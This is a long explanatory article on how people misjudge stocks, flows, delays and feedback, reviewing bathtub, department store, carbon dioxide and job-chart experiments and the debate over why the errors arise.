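# How people misjudge the delayed and accumulating effects of actions

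## Stocks, flows, delays and feedback

Many actions have effects that are delayed or accumulate. A shop manager orders goods that take weeks to arrive, a government borrows a bit more each year, and a programmer takes a shortcut that slows down every later change. Psychologists and management researchers have studied how well people work out a total from what flows in and out, place orders when deliveries are slow, trace an outcome to an earlier event, and weigh a quick gain against a harm that grows. People often do badly at these tasks, and researchers disagree about why. These difficulties also matter to anyone who has to approve or reject the actions of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) before the consequences are known.

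Much of this research shares a small vocabulary, which comes from a field called system dynamics.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment, such as the water in a tub, the goods in a warehouse or the money in an account. A flow is the rate at which something fills the stock (an inflow) or drains it (an outflow), and the net flow is the inflow minus the outflow. You can usually tell them apart by their units, because a stock is measured in litres or dollars and a flow in litres per second or dollars per year. *Thinking in Systems* (Meadows, 2008), an introductory book, also counts non-physical quantities as stocks, such as a person's reserve of goodwill toward others.

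A stock changes only through its flows. It rises only while the inflow exceeds the outflow, and it falls only while the outflow exceeds the inflow. When the two are equal it stays where it is, at whatever level it had reached by then. As an equation:

S(T) = S(0) + the sum of (inflow − outflow) over every period from 0 to T

Here S(0) is the stock at the start and S(T) is the stock at time T. If the flows vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral.

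In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) work through a simple case in which a tub starts with 100 litres of water. For four seconds the tap adds 75 litres a second while the drain removes 50, so the net flow is 25 litres a second. This adds 100 litres, bringing the total to 200. If the drain then removes 25 litres a second more than the tap adds, the tub is back to 100 litres after another four seconds.

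That case is easy because the flows hold steady. Suppose instead that someone starts with the same 100 litres and keeps turning the tap down, while the drain goes on taking 50 litres a second:

| Second | Inflow (litres) | Outflow (litres) | Net flow (litres) | Water at the end (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 50 | +25 | 125 |
| 2 | 65 | 50 | +15 | 140 |
| 3 | 55 | 50 | +5 | 145 |
| 4 | 45 | 50 | −5 | 140 |
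| 5 | 35 | 50 | −15 | 125 |

The water rises for three seconds even though the inflow is falling the whole time. It peaks when the inflow drops to the level of the outflow, well after the inflow itself peaked. Government debt works the same way. A deficit is roughly the net flow into the debt, so a government that runs deficits of 100 billion, 80 billion and 60 billion in successive years adds 240 billion to its debt, even though the deficit shrinks each year. Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, uses debt and deficits to make this point and notes that many people find it highly counterintuitive.

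The rule also means that anyone who wants a higher stock can reduce the outflow instead of raising the inflow. A company can enlarge its workforce by hiring more people or by losing fewer, though Meadows suspects that people notice inflows more readily than outflows. Another consequence is that stocks tend to change slowly, even when someone changes a flow abruptly. A fully open tap still takes time to fill the tub, and pollutants that took decades to gather in the stratosphere will take decades to leave it. This slowness can be useful, since a full warehouse lets a shop keep selling when a delivery doesn't arrive. But it also means that a harmful flow can continue for a long time before the stock reaches a level that alarms anyone.

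### Late effects and late news

A delay is the time between an action and its effect, or between an effect and the moment someone learns of it. The two kinds of delay can feel the same to the person waiting.

An effect can happen late, or people can learn of it late. If a shower has a long pipe between the mixer and the showerhead, a bather who turns the tap toward hot still gets the cold water already in the pipe, and no measurement at the showerhead would reveal the change yet. By contrast, a person who checks a bank balance once a month may have been overdrawn for three weeks without knowing it. Textbooks draw a related distinction between material delays, in the movement of things, and information delays, in the perception of them. Inghels (2020) points out in *Delays* that a delay always involves at least one stock, because whatever has gone in and not yet come out must be somewhere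 in between.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Faster measurement shortens the wait for information, so the account holder could check the balance every day. It doesn't help the bather, who has to remember how the tap is already set and wait for the water temperature to change before adjusting it again.

### The supply line

The supply line is everything someone has ordered or set in motion that has not yet arrived or taken effect. It is itself a stock, which orders fill and arrivals drain, and its proper size depends on the length of the delay. In an example from Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a retailer wants 1,000 units a week from a supplier who needs six weeks to deliver. The retailer must keep 6,000 units on order at all times, or deliveries will fall below 1,000 a week.

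Sterman compares two routines to show what happens when someone ignores the supply line. In one, a carpenter hammering a nail checks whether the head still sticks out, hits it if so, and checks again. This works well because each blow takes effect at once and the carpenter immediately sees the result, so there are no pending effects to track.

Now a diner applies the same routine in a restaurant. The diner checks for hunger, finds it, and orders a meal. A few minutes later the waiter passes again, and the diner, still hungry, orders another. This continues until the first plate arrives, by which time several more meals are on their way. Each check was accurate, but the diner considered only how far they were from being full and left out the meals already on order.

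People don't make this mistake in restaurants, but Sterman points out that many have burned dinner on an electric range because the coils go on heating the pot after the cook switches them off. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) lists more examples. For a drinker, the supply line is the alcohol in the stomach that has not yet reached the blood. For a farmer, it is the crop in the field, and for a property developer, it is the buildings still under construction. The supply line is much easier to see in some of these cases than in others. A diner remembers the order and can ask the waiter about it, but a developer may not know how many competitors have started building across town. In that case, failing to count their buildings is not obviously an error of thought.

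### Feedback

Feedback here means a circle of cause and effect in which a decision changes the conditions of later decisions, rather than the everyday sense of comments on how someone did. A firm that raises production may push down the price of its goods, drive up local wages and provoke its competitors, and it then makes its next production decision in the market that results. Sterman distinguishes this from merely learning the outcome of a choice.

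Balancing feedback corrects a deviation. When a room falls below 18°C, a thermostat switches the furnace on, then switches it off once the room has warmed up. Reinforcing feedback enlarges a deviation. A deposit of $100 at 7 percent annual interest earns $7 in the first year and $7.49 in the second, because the first year's interest also earns interest. The balance doubles in about ten years. Interest makes an unpaid debt grow in the same way.

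Delays cause trouble mainly in balancing loops, where they can make a stock swing above and below its target. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, a chapter of Meadows's book, describes a simulated car dealer who tries to keep ten days' worth of sales on the lot. On day 25, sales rise by 10 percent and stay there. Without delays, the inventory would quickly settle at its new level. But the dealer averages the last five days of sales to judge the trend, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for the factory to deliver. The inventory falls while the dealer confirms the trend and keeps falling while the cars are on their way, so the dealer orders more. When all the orders arrive, the lot overflows. The dealer then cuts orders too far, and the cycle repeats.

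Annoyed by the swings, the dealer decides to react faster. Averaging sales over two days instead of five makes almost no difference, or makes things slightly worse. Correcting the shortfall over two days instead of three makes the swings much larger, because the dealer piles up more orders before the earlier ones have come in. Reacting more slowly, by spreading the correction over six days, calms the system. Meadows says explicitly that the dealer is not stupid. Some of the information the dealer would need does not exist yet, and the dealer cannot make the factory deliver sooner.

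### Where system dynamics came from

System dynamics is a method for working out how stocks, flows, delays and feedback together produce a system's behaviour over time, usually with a computer simulation. Jay Forrester started it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s. He was an electrical engineer who had built control systems for radar during the Second World War and then early digital computers, and he joined MIT's new management school in 1956. In his 1989 speech *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls talking to people from General Electric who were puzzled by their household appliance plants. At times the plants were busy enough to need as many as four shifts, yet within a few years the company would be dismissing half the workers. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, these plants were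 in Kentucky, and employment there rose and fell in a cycle of about three years, which the ordinary business cycle did not seem to explain.

Forrester asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, then calculated their effects by hand in a notebook, with columns for inventories, employees and orders. Each week's figures determined the next week's hiring, which changed the figures again. Employment could rise and fall even when customers' orders stayed constant. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Jay Forrester’s Shock to the System* likens this to a thermostat that responds to the temperature too late, so the building gets too hot and then too cold whatever the weather. Computer programs soon replaced the notebook, and Forrester published the field's first book, *Industrial Dynamics*, in 1961.

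The General Electric case set the direction for much of the later work. The managers had been looking for a cause in the market, but Forrester found that their own rules for hiring and stocking were sufficient to cause the instability. This raised a question for both psychologists and engineers about why competent people would run a plant by rules that destabilized it and then blame the customers.

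### What "misperception of feedback" claims

*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) argues that people act as if delays, pending effects and their own influence on the system were absent or smaller than they are. People correct a shortfall too aggressively and pay too little attention to what is already in the supply line. They also treat their circumstances as something that happens to them, even though their earlier decisions helped produce those circumstances. Some of the best-known evidence comes from the beer distribution game, a four-player simulation of a supply chain.

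Sterman argues that people's rules of thumb are sensible for a simpler world. Ordering more when the shelf is low works well for a small shop whose orders have no noticeable effect on its supplier. It causes trouble when the orders are large enough to use up the supplier's capacity and lengthen the wait for everyone, including the shop that placed them. Booth Sweeney and Sterman later suggested that people may misunderstand something more basic, the relation between a stock and its flows. Researchers now call this error stock-flow failure.

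The word "misperception", though, assumes that the fault lies in how people see the system. An observer sees only behaviour, such as a manager ordering too much, and several different faults could cause it. Drinking, which Sterman uses as an everyday example of a neglected supply line, shows how different these faults can be. Three guests at a party might each take a fourth drink within the hour and regret it.

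One guest feels fairly sober and, not knowing that alcohol takes time to reach the blood, concludes that they can drink more. Another knows about the delay and could explain it, but badly underestimates how much three quick drinks will add over the next half hour. The last also knows about the delay and predicts the evening and the following morning quite accurately, but has the drink anyway because tonight matters more to them than tomorrow. The first guest does not see the structure, the second sees it but reasons wrongly from it, and the third reasons correctly but prefers the present.

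Explaining how the body absorbs alcohol might help the guest who had never heard of the lag, and a chart of drinks against time might help the guest who miscalculated. Neither would do much for the guest who prefers the present, who understands the facts and may not have made a mistake at all. Similarly, more information is a good remedy for a manager who postpones maintenance without knowing that wear accumulates, but it is close to useless if the manager expects to be in another job by the time the machines break down.

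A poor result may also be nobody's fault. The car dealer, for example, could not have known on day 25 that the new customers would keep coming. A poor result therefore proves little until someone has worked out how well a careful person could have done with the same information. To test whether people reason wrongly, researchers need a problem that provides all the relevant information, has no effects still to come, and does not reward impatience. The bathtub problem comes close to meeting these conditions.

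## Working out a total from what flows in and out

### The bathtub and the department store

Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave graduate students a picture of a bathtub and a graph of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to draw the amount of water in the tub over time. In one version the tap switches back and forth between two steady rates, one faster than the drain and one slower, so the inflow on the graph looks like a row of square blocks. The amount of water rises in a straight line at the faster rate and falls in a straight line at the slower one, so the correct drawing is a zigzag. In a harder version the inflow rises and falls in straight lines, and the amount of water follows a series of curves. Cronin and Gonzalez (2007) report in *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems* that 36 percent of the students answered correctly.

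Someone could understand how the tub fills and drains but still be bad at drawing curves. Sterman's department store task avoids this problem because people answer it by writing down a time. Its graph has two lines, which show how many people enter and leave the store each minute over half an hour. The task asks when the most people entered, when the most people left, when the most people were in the store and when the fewest were. Each question has a box for "can't be determined". The first two questions only check that a person can read the graph, and the other two are about the stock.

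Answering these questions doesn't require any counting. As long as the line for entering is above the line for leaving, the store is filling up. The lines cross at minute 13, and from then on more people leave than enter, so that is when the store is fullest.

Since the number of people rises until minute 13 and falls afterwards, the low point must be either the start or the end. Which one it is depends on the areas between the two lines. The area before the lines cross is the number of people the store gains, and the area after is the number it loses. The loss is twice the gain, so the store ends with fewer people than it started with and is emptiest at minute 30. Judging the areas by eye isn't hard. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) asked 12 support staff at MIT's management school which area was larger, and all 12 chose correctly.

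The same researchers made a twelve-minute version with smaller numbers. The last column here keeps a running total of the net flow:

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net flow | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
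| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

The store gains 12 people by the end of minute 6, stays level in minute 7 and then loses 24. It is fullest at minutes 6 to 7 and emptiest at minute 12.

The minutes that stand out most are all wrong answers to when the store is fullest or emptiest. The most people enter in minute 4, and the most leave in minute 11. The largest net inflow comes in minute 2, when the number of people in the store has risen by only half as much as it eventually will. The largest net outflow comes in minute 9, but the store then still holds one more person than it did at the start, so it is not at its emptiest.

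### How students answered

Cronin and colleagues gave the half-hour graph to 173 students at the start of an MIT course on systems thinking. All of them had taken calculus, and 71 percent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They had about ten minutes, and the exercise didn't count toward their grade. The researchers accepted any answer within a minute of the right one.

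About 95 percent of the students correctly said when the most people entered and when the most left. Only 44 percent knew when the store was fullest, and 31 percent when it was emptiest. These were their most common answers to the two questions about the stock:

| Answer | What happens then | Chose it as fullest | Chose it as emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 4 | Most people enter | 3.5% | 0.6% |
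| Minute 8 | Largest net inflow | 28.9% | 0% |
| Minute 13 | The lines cross | 43.9% (correct) | 2.3% |
| Minute 17 | Largest net outflow | 3.5% | 29.5% |
| Minute 21 | Most people leave | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Minute 30 | The graph ends | 0.6% | 31.2% (correct) |
| Can't be determined | | 16.8% | 24.9% |

"Can't be determined" would be a fair answer if the question asked how many people were in the store, because the graph doesn't show the starting number. But that number doesn't affect when the store was fullest or emptiest. People who chose this answer may have been looking for a number they didn't need.

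The other common wrong answers were minute 8 for when the store was fullest and minute 17 for when it was emptiest, and the two were about equally common. In four further experiments, the researchers changed the display, the story, the incentives and the preparation, but many people still made the same errors.

### The correlation heuristic

Someone who thought that a stock follows the same pattern as its inflow or net flow would look at minutes 8 and 17. Booth Sweeney and Sterman called this mistaken rule pattern matching, and Cronin and colleagues call it the correlation heuristic. A person who uses it expects the stock to be highest when the inflow or net inflow is highest, and lowest when the outflow or net outflow is highest.

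Most of the students who made this mistake picked the minute with the largest net flow. Fifty named minute 8 as the fullest, while only six named minute 4, when the most people came in. So most of them understood that people leaving matter as much as people entering, but they treated the difference between the two in a single minute as the total, without adding the differences from the minutes before it.

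However, a single time given as an answer is rather weak evidence that someone is using a rule. In an experiment of their own, Cronin and Gonzalez found that almost all the wrong answers fell on the peaks of the lines or the widest gaps between them, which are also the points that stand out most on the graph. A person with no idea how to solve the problem might write down a point that looks important.

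Cronin and colleagues therefore asked 282 students from a later year of the course to draw the number of people in the store over the half hour. Each student received one of eight pairs of lines showing people entering and leaving. The axes had no numbers of people, so there was nothing to calculate. A drawing counted as correct if it rose, fell and bent in the right places. Of the students, 54 percent drew a correct path. Of the wrong drawings, 71 percent had exactly the same shape as the inflow or the net flow.

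When both flows were constant, 83 percent of students worked out the total correctly, but only 19 percent did when the inflow followed an S-shape.

Copying the shape of the inflow is also a much worse mistake in some conditions than in others. In one condition, the inflow starts level with the outflow and climbs steadily, so the number of people in the store should rise along a steepening curve. More than half of the students got this wrong, but nearly all of those drew a straight rising line, which at least goes in the right direction. In another condition, the inflow climbs but stays below the outflow until the very end, so the number of people falls the whole time. About 18 percent of the students in this condition copied the rising inflow, which would mean that the store fills up while more people leave than enter. When the inflow shrank but stayed above the outflow, about 15 percent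 drew the number of people falling.

So the 71 percent includes many people who misjudged only the curvature. Outright contradictions were less common, but one in six is still a lot for technically trained graduate students who were basically being asked whether a tub was filling or draining.

### When the rule works

The correlation heuristic gives the right answer when the net flow grows exponentially (by the same percentage in every period). Suppose a stock starts at 1 and the net flow is 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years. The stock rises to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The flow and the stock both double every year, so their graphs have the same shape.

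A net flow of e^(gt), where g is the growth rate, produces a stock of e^(gt)/g if the stock starts at 1/g. If it starts at any other value, the stock differs from e^(gt)/g by a constant, which matters less as the stock grows. Cronin and colleagues call the match between the shapes of the flow and the stock an accident, since only an exponential function has the same shape as its accumulated total.

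The rule fails as soon as the net flow stops growing. If the net flow in the example levels off at 8, the stock keeps climbing, to 24, 32 and 40.

Many economic quantities grow roughly exponentially for decades, which may help explain why people trust the rule. Between 1950 and 2005, the annual US deficit and the national debt had a correlation of 0.80. Someone who concluded from those years that the debt follows the deficit would have seen little evidence against it, but would wrongly predict what happens to the debt when the deficit falls.

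### Carbon dioxide

Greenhouse gas emissions have also grown strongly for a long time, and much of climate policy concerns what happens when they stop growing. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) tested how well people could work out what happens then.

In one study, 212 graduate students at MIT read a description of how emissions, the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and global temperature are related, taken from a summary for policymakers by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. They also learned that people were emitting carbon dioxide about twice as fast as the oceans and living things were removing it. They then saw a scenario in which the concentration gradually rises to 400 parts per million, about 8 percent above its level in 2000, and stabilizes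 by 2100. (The actual concentration was still below 400 at the time.) They had to draw the future removal of carbon dioxide, and then the emissions that would fit the scenario.

The atmosphere works like the tub. The concentration can hold steady only if emissions equal removal, so emissions must fall until the two lines meet. Students can work this out without knowing any climate science, because the correct line for emissions depends on their own estimate of removal.

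Eighty-four percent of the students drew lines that broke the rules of accumulation. Nearly two-thirds let emissions exceed removal throughout and still expected the concentration to stabilize. Typically, they drew emissions rising a little and then levelling off, like the concentration in the scenario. The students were given the stock and had to infer the flow, so they applied the correlation heuristic in the opposite direction from those who worked on the department store problem.

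Sterman and Booth Sweeney link this error to complacency about the climate. Many people say that climate change is a serious risk but that governments can wait and see before making costly cuts. Waiting looks much safer to people who wrongly believe that the concentration stops rising when emissions stop rising. But people may also want to wait because cuts are expensive or because they doubt the forecasts, and the drawings don't measure how much of the public's reluctance comes from misunderstanding stocks.

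### Other groups, including medical students

Researchers in several countries have repeated these tasks. *Bathtub Dynamics Revisited* (Kapmeier, Happach and Tilebein, 2014) lists studies of high school, undergraduate, MBA and doctoral students in fields including business, engineering, environmental studies, biology and the humanities. Most of these studies found similarly poor performance, though their percentages are not directly comparable because many of them translated or changed the tasks.

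Cronin and Gonzalez gave the original graph to 81 students, mostly undergraduates, at a private North American university. Some read that it showed people in a store, and others that it showed money moving in and out of a checking account. Between 32 and 43 percent of each group found the peak of the stock, and the bank account was no easier than the store. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reports the same difficulty with the department store task in an experiment with 400 participants.

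Medical students are worth testing because doctors have to track accumulations in their patients. For example, when a patient who can't drink receives fluid through a drip and loses it as urine, someone has to know whether the total in the body is going up or down. *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure* (Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter, 2010) compared 180 medical students with 180 undergraduates from a non-medical school in the same city. Each participant answered the four questions about one of six stories, all of which used the same graph.

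More than 90 percent of both groups read the flows correctly. The medical students did better on the stock, with 29 percent finding its peak against 13 percent of the undergraduates. The results for the peak varied greatly between stories:

| Story | Medical students correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|
| People in a store | about two-thirds | 27% |
| Body weight | 47% | 30% |
| Body fluids | 33% | 3% |
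| Bone tissue | 14% | 13% |
| Body temperature | 7% | 3% |
| Blood glucose | 6% | 0% |

The medical students did best on the non-medical story about the store and very badly on bone, temperature and glucose. Their errors often fit the pattern expected from the correlation heuristic. On each of the stock questions, 34 percent of the students chose the minute with the largest net flow in the relevant direction. Students with more years of medical school did no better than those with fewer.

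Brunstein and colleagues conclude that experience in a field does little to prevent stock-flow failure. The evidence is somewhat shaky because the medical students had completed only a year and a half of training on average, and they answered online while the undergraduates answered on paper. Kapmeier and colleagues add that some of the medical stories may have been harder to understand.

Another problem with the glucose story is that its two lines show the production of glucagon and insulin, hormones that raise and lower blood sugar. Neither hormone is itself a flow of glucose or measured in units of glucose, so a student who knew some physiology might reasonably have hesitated to subtract one line from the other. The fluids story is a cleaner test, because the fluid entering and leaving the body is measured in the same units. Ten of the 30 medical students answered it correctly, compared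 with one undergraduate, so knowledge of the subject may have helped. But two-thirds of the medical students still couldn't say when the patient had the most fluid.

Kapmeier and colleagues are more optimistic that experience helps. They gave business students problems set in business, engineering and everyday life, and the students mostly did better on the business ones. The students even did better on a complicated pattern from their own field than on a simpler one from a less familiar field. Familiarity with an object such as a bathtub may not help in the same way, because people rarely analyse one.

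### The same numbers as totals or as changes

All of these tasks require people to convert a flow into a stock or a stock into a flow. Outside the laboratory, people often form an opinion from whichever one the chart shows, without trying to convert it.

In *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows*, Spiller, Reinholtz and Maglio showed 100 people a chart of private-sector jobs in the United States from 2007 to 2013. Half saw the total number of jobs each month, which is a stock. The other half saw the number of jobs gained or lost each month, which is a flow. During 2009, Barack Obama's first year as president, the economy was still losing jobs, but the losses were shrinking. The total therefore fell throughout the year while the monthly change rose toward zero.

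The participants then judged Obama's effect on the economy in that year. Among those who saw totals, 60 percent said he had made it worse and 24 percent said he had made it better. Among those who saw monthly changes, 8 percent said worse and 66 percent said better. On average, the people who saw totals also dated the start of the recovery seven months later than those who saw monthly changes. In a second experiment with 200 people, which chart people saw had a larger effect on their opinion of Obama than whether they called themselves conservative or liberal.

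Charts of changes sometimes make the economy look worse than charts of totals do. In 2010 the economy added jobs at a roughly steady rate, so the total climbed while the monthly change stayed flat. When Spiller and colleagues asked a new group about that year, 80 percent of those who saw totals said the economy had improved, compared with 58 percent of those who saw changes. People seemed to judge the economy by the slope of whichever line they saw.

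Unlike the department store task, these questions have no single right answer. There were fewer jobs at the end of 2009 than at the beginning, but the losses had slowed, and a person could sensibly give more weight to either fact. It is harder to defend a judgment that changes depending on which chart the person sees.

Some participants might have mistaken the chart of changes for a chart of totals. Spiller and colleagues checked this in a later experiment with 605 people and invented data, asking participants to state the last total, the one before it and the difference between them. In one of the patterns, the total grew every year, but by less each time. Among people who read the data correctly, 97 percent of those who saw totals forecast that the total would keep rising, compared with 25 percent of those who saw yearly changes. When people who misread the data were included, the figures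 were 96 and 15 percent. A third group saw both charts side by side, and 68 percent of those who read the data correctly forecast a rise.

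## Whether stock-flow errors lie in the reasoner or in the question

Researchers agree that people do badly on the department store task but disagree about why. Cronin and colleagues argue that many people, including highly educated ones, don't understand how flows add up to a stock. Their critics argue that most people do understand this, but the usual graphs and questions keep them from showing it. Both sides have tested their view by changing the task and checking whether scores rise.

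### Easier versions of the same problem

The half-hour graph contains 60 numbers, which might simply be too many to take in. Cronin and colleagues therefore gave the twelve-minute version to students in a later year of the MIT course. Each student saw the flows as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a written list:

| Display | Students | Knew when the store was fullest | Knew when it was emptiest |
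|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| Table | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| Written list | 59 | 47% | 42% |

None of the displays eliminated the errors. Students who saw the short line graph did only slightly better than those who saw the long one, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Trouble reading graphs doesn't explain the errors either, since students were better at picking out the busiest minutes from a graph than from a table or a list.

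The bar graph may have helped, though. Its lead of 17 percentage points over the line graph fell just short of statistical significance, but with groups of about 60 people, a real difference of that size will often fail to reach significance.

The display also changed which mistakes people made. Among students who got the fullest minute wrong, 44 percent of those with the line graph chose the minute with the largest net inflow, compared with 3 percent of those with the table. That minute is easy to spot on a line graph, where the gap between the lines is widest, but finding it in a table takes a dozen subtractions. Students with the table didn't do better overall, and most of those who went wrong said the answer couldn't be determined. So people may fall back on the correlation heuristic when a graph makes it easy, rather than fail because of it.

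A more familiar story might also help people recognize the problem. Forty-seven undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University saw the original graph with one of three stories: people in a store, water in a bathtub, or the speeds of two cars, where the stock is the distance between them. Only 22 percent of the store group, 23 percent of the bathtub group (three of 13 people) and 38 percent of the car group correctly identified when the stock peaked. The researchers conclude that familiarity doesn't help, as Cronin and Gonzalez had earlier. But these groups had only 13 to 18 people each, far too few to rule out a sizeable benefit.

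To test whether people make these errors because they don't try hard enough, the researchers told 32 undergraduates at George Mason University that they could leave as soon as all their answers were right, and would otherwise have to stay for an hour. An experimenter marked the wrong answers but gave no other help. On the first attempt, 16 percent found when the store was fullest and 13 percent when it was emptiest, compared with 19 and 22 percent in a group of 37 students without the incentive.

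Learning that an answer was wrong didn't help much at first. Of the 27 students who initially misidentified the fullest minute, four got it right on the second try. Students needed 4.6 attempts on average to answer both stock questions correctly, and six never found the fullest minute. The later successes are hard to interpret, because only a few minutes stand out on the graph and a student could have tried them one after another.

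Many of these students were confident in their answers and expressed disbelief when they learned that they were wrong. Their confidence may be why the incentive had so little effect, since people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it.

The strongest evidence that some people lack the concept of accumulation comes from a warm-up exercise that 37 George Mason students did before a simple version of the task. A store starts empty, and for five minutes ten people enter and five leave every minute. The students had to write down how many people were in the store each minute. The correct answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, but 18 of the 37 got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the net flow.

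This problem has constant flows and a known starting number, and it asks for the total directly. Some students may have read "each minute" as asking for the change in each minute. But nine of the 19 who did the exercise correctly still couldn't say when the store in the next graph was fullest, and none of the 18 who failed it could.

### The same problem in words

Much of the evidence for the other side comes from Fischer's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity* (2015), which argues that the usual tasks underestimate people. In one experiment, Fischer, Degen and Funke tested 107 students and members of the public, with an average age of 48. Each participant answered one problem with three possible answers, no graph, and few or no numbers.

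In one problem, a tap has been running for ten minutes into a bathtub with a leaky drain, and the water has now reached the right level. Participants had to choose whether to open the tap a little, leave it alone or close it a little to keep the water there. Ninety-eight percent correctly chose to close it a little. In another problem, about how to make the money in a piggy bank grow, 90 percent answered correctly.

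In the third problem, participants were told that carbon dioxide emissions are twice as high as absorption and asked what would happen to the concentration if emissions fell by 30 percent. The concentration would still rise, because emissions would be 1.4 times absorption. Seventy percent answered correctly.

The average score across the three problems was 86 percent, much higher than MIT students scored on the department store task. But guessing would produce the right answer a third of the time, and the answer to the piggy bank problem is nearly obvious from its options, which are to take out less money than you put in, more, or the same amount. The carbon dioxide problem is a better test because someone who expects the stock to follow its inflow will get it wrong, and 30 percent of people missed it.

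The same participants also saw graphs of carbon dioxide flows and of children entering and leaving a playground. They had to say in words which flows would produce a certain change in the stock, and then draw them. In words, 89 percent were right, but only 57 percent could draw the same answer.

Most of the drawing errors concerned the playground, where the number of children had to stay constant. This requires equal flows, so the two lines should coincide. Only 35 percent drew this correctly, and 22 percent drew parallel lines with a clear gap between them. Some people apparently knew that the flows had to be equal but gave the lines equal slopes instead of equal values. Some of the MIT students who drew emissions above removal may have made the same mistake. It probably doesn't account for all of them, because drawing emissions above removal was far more common at MIT than parallel lines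 were here.

In an earlier study with 170 participants, Fischer and Degen gave people a written list of how many customers entered and left a store, with or without the number who were there at the start. Only 40 percent answered correctly without the starting number, compared with 80 percent with it. Since the answer doesn't depend on that number, Fischer concludes that many people were trying to calculate a running total and got stuck.

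This is good evidence for the critics' view, because a person who adds arrivals to a starting number and subtracts departures knows how a stock accumulates. That view is consistent with many students saying the answer couldn't be determined, but it's harder to reconcile with the warm-up exercise at George Mason, where half the students failed even though the store started empty.

### Directions and paths

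The verbal problems only require people to know whether a stock rises, falls or stays level. In a drawing task, people have to work out its whole path. This could explain much of the difference in scores, and the drawings that Cronin and colleagues collected from MIT students offer a way to check. Counting the straight lines that went in the right direction as correct changes the results considerably:

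| Flows on the graph | Correct path | Correct direction (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow starts level with the outflow and climbs | 44% | 94% |
| Inflow falls but stays above the outflow | 56% | 76% |
| Inflow climbs but stays below the outflow until the end | 58% | 69% |

The middle row has the same structure as the verbal carbon dioxide problem, in which emissions fall but remain above absorption. At least 76 percent of the MIT students got the direction right from a graph, compared with 70 percent of Fischer's participants who read the problem in words. The comparison is rough because the two groups had very different educations, but it suggests that the verbal problems are easier largely because they require less of the reader.

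It also suggests that most of the MIT students could tell whether a store was filling or emptying. They had much more trouble judging how fast it filled, especially when the inflow followed a curve. Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure* that more complicated flows also produced more complicated stocks in this experiment, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the difficulty.

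But the difference between directions and paths can't explain the results of the department store task, where the direction alone is enough to find the minute when the most people were in the store. If most people can judge the direction, most of the MIT students should have found that minute.

### Misleading cues in the department store task

Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, attribute the errors to how the task is set up. Participants are never asked directly whether the number of people is rising or falling. The first two questions draw attention to the peaks of the lines, which are already prominent because the lines are jagged. The "can't be determined" box suggests that a question may have no answer, and the difficult question about the minute with the fewest people may make participants doubt themselves.

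Their first experiment, with engineering students at the Helsinki University of Technology, seems to confirm this. They smoothed the lines, removed the box and the two questions about flows, and added an opening question about when the number of people in the store increased and decreased. Of the 32 students who received this version, 88 percent found when the store was fullest and 72 percent found when it was emptiest. Of the 37 who received the original version, 41 percent found when it was fullest and 24 percent when it was emptiest.

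Another 63 students did about as well when they answered the new questions using the original jagged graph, so the jagged lines were probably not the main obstacle. However, this experiment had no comparison group.

In the largest comparison, the researchers again used the jagged graph without the box or the flow questions, but asked about increases and decreases in two separate questions. Of the 113 people given this version, 58 percent found the fullest minute, compared with 57 percent of the 106 given the original. There was no significant gain on the emptiest minute either. It isn't clear why splitting one question into two would remove such a large benefit.

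The last experiment, with 201 people in a popular philosophy class, also gave mixed results. On the original version, 44 percent found when the store was fullest. Leaving out the question about the emptiest minute raised this to 69 percent, and asking people to explain in writing how to use the graph raised it to 70 percent. But with both changes together, only 55 percent got it right, which was not reliably better than the original.

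If the flow questions mislead people, putting the stock questions first should also help. Hämäläinen et al. and Cronin et al. both tried this, and it made no difference.

The opening question may have helped mainly by giving students a hint. A student who has just written that the store fills until minute 13 and then empties has almost found the fullest minute. The high scores therefore show what people can do with help, and don't necessarily mean that the original task measured their understanding badly. The answers to the opening question are more informative. In the first two experiments, 81 and 89 percent of participants correctly said when the number of people in the store rose and fell, as did about three-quarters in the large comparison. Many people seem to know the rule but don't think to use it when asked about a peak.

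### Details and the whole picture

People might overlook the rule because they concentrate on details of the graph. Gonzalez and colleagues describe a study by Korzilius and others in which participants thought aloud as they worked on the department store task. The participants mostly talked about the peaks and the differences between them.

Fischer and Gonzalez tested this explanation with 148 people online. They showed participants figures such as a large triangle made of small squares, and asked which was more similar, a figure with the same overall shape or one with the same small parts. People who tended to match the overall shape did better on the department store task and used the correlation heuristic less.

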